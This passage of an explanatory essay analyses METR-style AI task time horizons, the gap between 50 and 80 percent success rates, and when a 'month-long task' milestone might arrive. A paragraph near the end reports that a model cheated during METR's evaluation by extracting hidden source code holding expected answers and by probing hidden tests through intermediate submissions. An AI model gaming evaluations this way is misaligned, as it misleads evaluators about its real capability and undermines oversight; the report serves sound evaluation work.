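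The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses 80 percent. Its later milestone is the "Automated Coder", which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as the full automation of coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition includes no duration or success rate. The project uses the 80 percent horizon only to estimate when an AI system would meet the definition.

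The required duration is much less certain than the success rate. In 2025, Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need an 80 percent horizon of 10 years of work on tasks like METR's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. By comparison, changing the success rate from 80 to 50 percent changes the horizon by a factor of about five or six. In April 2026, Kokotajlo reduced his median requirement for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

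By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were unsure what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the simple version of their model, Kokotajlo's median estimate for an Automated Coder is a 20-fold speed-up. Using uplift avoids having to choose a success rate, because the time engineers spend checking and redoing an agent's work already reduces the speed-up. But uplift is hard to measure, and part of their evidence comes from surveys in which employees estimate it themselves.

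Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was about the length of METR-style software tasks that agents could complete with a 50 percent success rate. In January her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The same post mentions agents "consistently" doing 80-hour tasks, which is a much stricter standard than 50 percent success.

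Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts AI time horizons at two success rates on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the end of 2026, it predicts a 50 percent horizon of years to decades, but a 90 percent horizon of hours or days. If that is right, the same AI systems would far exceed a month-long milestone that required 50 percent success but fall far short of one that required 90 percent, even on the work that suits them best.

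## Turning a success rate into a date for a milestone

A milestone that requires 80 percent success arrives later than one that requires 50 percent, because T80 must still grow to the length T50 has already reached. If horizons double at a steady pace, the delay depends only on the doubling time and the ratio between the two horizons.

### The delay formula

Suppose T50 doubles every D months and is always the same multiple of T_p, the horizon at a higher success rate. When T50 reaches the length that a milestone requires, T_p still has to grow by a factor of T50/T_p. That takes log2(T50/T_p) doublings, so

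delay = D × log2(T50 / T_p)

The wait between 50 and 80 percent success is the same for day-long tasks as for month-long ones, because the formula doesn't include the milestone's length.

Ord made this calculation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, using a doubling time of seven months and a constant hazard. T80 would reach any given length about 1 year after T50, T90 about 2 years after, and T99 about 4 years after. Each further nine of reliability would take about 2 more years. Ord rounded these figures. To the nearest month, the first three delays are 11, 19 and 43 months.

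Horizons have since doubled faster, which shortens the delays. However, the gap between T50 and T80 is wider than a constant hazard would produce, and this lengthens them. Faisal, writing about the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives similar estimates of about 3 months for models released in 2025 and 4 months for those released in 2024 and 2025 together. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's earlier plot.

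A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold every year. At that pace, a ratio of 10 between two horizons means a delay of one year, and a ratio of 100 means two years. The table gives the delays for Claude Opus 4.6 at this pace, including those for Barry's fit in which all models share a slope.

| Success curve | Delay to 80% | Delay to 90% | Delay to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6 months | 10 months | 22 months |
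| Log-logistic, common slope of 0.84 | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Log-logistic, slope of 0.59 | 12 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| Weibull, κ of 0.49 | 12 months | 20 months | 45 months |

With the measured ratio of 10.3, the 80 percent delay is about a year, as in Ord's calculation, even though horizons double about twice as fast. At 99 percent, the delay depends mainly on which curve is used, because this model's T99 ranges from seven seconds to 10 minutes across the curves.

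The delay is also the time agents take to improve from 50 percent to the higher success rate on tasks of one fixed length. On the log-logistic curve, each doubling of T50 multiplies the odds of success at every length by 2^β, which is about 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The odds are 1 at 50 percent success, 4 at 80 percent and 99 at 99 percent. Under a constant hazard, each doubling replaces the success rate with its square root, so successive doublings would raise it from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99 percent.

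For a month-long milestone, the relevant slope is the one among long tasks. A single slope fitted across the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is probably too shallow for longer tasks, so the true delays could be shorter than those calculated with a slope of 0.59.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

The formula assumes that the ratio of T50 to T80 stays the same as agents improve. METR's first study supports this, since T50 and T80 doubled at almost the same pace. But the margin of error on the doubling time was about 40 days for T50 alone, so the ratio could have drifted undetected. Stronger evidence is that a common slope predicts success on held-out tasks better than separate slopes do.

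In the published figures for newer models, however, T50 grew faster than T80. Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, T50 rose from 92 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.3 months. T80 rose from 20 to 70 minutes, doubling every 5.4 months, though the two models' figures come from different versions of METR's suite.

Readers discussed this divergence in the comments on *METR Time Horizons*. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6's T80 lies close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, so only its T50 looks like a jump. Another suggested that noise had inflated recent T50s, which fits Barry's finding that failures on very short tasks account for most of the apparent widening.

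Past models also provide a rough check on the delay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of 59 minutes in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a T80 of 42 minutes in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a T80 of 70 minutes in February 2026. So T80 reached 59 minutes about 9 to 12 months after T50 did.

Ord calculated a 14-month lag between T50 and T80 reaching the same task length, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T50/T80 ratio of about 4 and a doubling time of seven months. With the same ratio and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives 7 months. That is too short because the published ratio had widened by the time T80 reached that length. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 10.3 gives 12 months.

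The formula therefore depends on the ratio at the later date, which nobody knows yet. If the ratio keeps growing, even the longest delays in the table could be too short. If the growth is mostly an artefact of the fit, 9 months is a better estimate of the 80 percent delay than 12.

### Dating a month-long milestone

The same method can put dates on "AI can do month-long tasks", where a month is 167 working hours, though these dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. The method has to start from a T50 that METR considers reliable, and few recent ones qualify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

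Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Mythos Preview a T50 of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are that long. Because a lower bound is a poor start for a trend, the calculation starts from Claude Opus 4.6's T50 of 12 hours in February 2026.

Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 14 months, which puts the 50 percent milestone in March 2027. Adding the delays to that date gives the dates for higher success rates. The common-slope column instead starts from 8 hours 20 minutes, the T50 of the common-slope fit.

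| Success rate | Constant hazard | Common slope of 0.84 | Slope of 0.59 | Slope of 0.59, range from the T50 interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | March 2027 | May 2027 | March 2027 | June 2026 to August 2027 |
| 80% | September 2027 | February 2028 | March 2028 | July 2027 to August 2028 |
| 99% | January 2029 | October 2029 | July 2030 | November 2029 to December 2030 |

The Weibull curve gives the same dates as the 0.59 slope for success rates of 50 and 80 percent, and a date around the end of 2030 for 99 percent.

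The last column uses the 95 percent interval for T50 that Cotra reports, 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, but the dates differ by only 13 months because a twofold error in T50 moves a date by one doubling time. The early dates for 80 and 99 percent are probably too early because they assume that a T50 of 66 hours would come with a T80 of more than six hours. A T50 that high would more likely reflect a shallower curve.

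The ranges also leave out uncertainty about the doubling time, which matters most at high success rates. With the 0.59 slope, a doubling time of 3 months would bring the 99 percent date forward to October 2029, and a doubling time of 4 months would delay it to January 2031.

Errors in the human times have a smaller effect. If ErnestScribbler's systematic error of a factor of 2.3 were real, it would move every date by a little over four months. Counting failed human attempts would bring the dates forward by one or two months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. One untested source of bias is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Their times would make the hardest tasks look too short, and the true doubling time could be different.

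The reports from November 2026 allow a partial check of these estimates. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a T50 of 12 hours in February would grow to about 75 hours by the November update, and the common-slope estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes would grow to about 52. If the reported week-long tasks mean a T50 of 40 hours, the common-slope estimate was closer, and the milestone was not reached in June 2026, the earliest date in the table. Restarting from 40 hours in November puts the month-long milestone at about July 2027 for 50 percent success and, with the common slope, about March 2028 for 80 percent.

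TH2 should make such dates less dependent on extrapolation because it includes tasks much longer than TH1.1's 30-hour limit, but the human times for those longer tasks are estimates. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an open-ended task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This progress can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

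### If growth speeds up or slows down

METR found that an exponential trend fit the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. But growth had already sped up in 2024, and there is some evidence that it has sped up again.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

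Time horizons don't yet show that growth has doubled in speed. That would have cut the doubling time from about 4 months to 2, but the reported figure is 3.6 months. However, an average over a longer period could hide a recent change.

If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months and stayed there, every delay would halve. If instead the first doubling after February 2026 took 3.6 months and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, T50 would reach 167 hours in 12 months rather than 14. The table shows how much longer the higher success rates would take.

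| Delay after T50 reaches 167 hours | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, slope of 0.59 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 99%, constant hazard | 22 months | 11 months |
| 99%, slope of 0.59 | 40 months | 17 months |
| 99%, Weibull | 45 months | 18 months |

The delay shrinks most for high success rates, because they need more doublings and the later doublings are the quickest. The choice of curve also matters less, since the 99 percent delays now differ by 7 months instead of 23. But the same assumption makes every horizon infinite after 36 months, so at best it roughly describes a limited period.

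An earlier forecast of this kind was too optimistic about T80. When tdo relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, a reader noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* put T80 at four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a T80 of 42 minutes.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning has driven the recent gains, and that companies can't keep multiplying their spending on it once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets. With the 0.59 slope, if the doubling time had returned to seven months in February 2026, the month-long milestone would arrive in April 2028 at 50 percent success, April 2030 at 80 percent and October 2034 at 99 percent. The pace reported in November doesn't show such a slowdown.

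The doubling time may also differ between fields. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. A doubling time of 3.6 months may therefore give the wrong date for a milestone in legal or scientific work.

### What a checkable milestone has to state

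Nobody can date the milestone "AI can do month-long tasks" without first specifying what counts as doing them. The type of task alone can change the date by years. In March 2026, Cotra noted that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on another system, jobs that would take people weeks or months. She thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks specified this precisely.

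The milestone would come later in other kinds of work. METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which would add 19 to 24 months if both double every 3.6 months. At the same doubling rate, Naam's factor of 33 between forecasts and OpenAI's internal work would add about 18 months if the gap doesn't grow.

The duration needs a definition too. A month could mean 167 working hours or 720 clock hours, and agents would reach the longer one nearly eight months later. The definition should also specify whether the duration is for a person who already knows the project, and whether someone measured it or only estimated it.

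It should also rule out bundles of separate jobs, because people can usually divide a month's work among a team. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, a project that would take one person a month but a large team four days is a four-day task.

A success rate of 80 percent can be an average over tasks or a requirement for each task, and an agent that always fails a fifth of the tasks can meet the average but not the requirement. The date of a milestone also depends on how many attempts must succeed. Merlet Echavarría's horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than T50, so a milestone based on it would come four or five months after the ordinary 50 percent milestone. A milestone that required only one success in four attempts would come before the ordinary one.

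The milestone's definition also has to include who does the measuring and how they treat cheating. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before the model's release, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and handled cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's summary before publication, which is a reason to agree in advance on what the tester may publish.

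Even a good tester may not measure the right model before a milestone's deadline. As of May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and producing one can take weeks. Anyone setting a deadline should therefore specify whether the agent must be released or the result published before that date.

A checkable version of "AI can do month-long tasks" might read:

> An AI agent released to the public by 31 March 2028 has an average success rate above 80 percent on month-long software engineering tasks. To show this, it must complete at least 28 of 30 unrelated tasks, with one attempt at each and no human help. Each task takes a professional new to the project about 167 working hours, based on timing at least one person, and cannot be split into independent parts. METR chooses the tasks, runs the test, counts cheating as failure and publishes the result by the end of 2028.

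An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would complete 28 or more of the 30 tasks only about 4 percent of the time, so passing is good evidence of a rate above 80 percent. The test is strict, because even an agent with a 90 percent success rate would fail it more than half the time. Timing one person on each task would also take about 5,000 hours, roughly twice the total for human attempts in METR's first study. Requiring a fitted T80 of 167 hours on TH2 instead would take much less time, but the result would again depend on the choice of curve.
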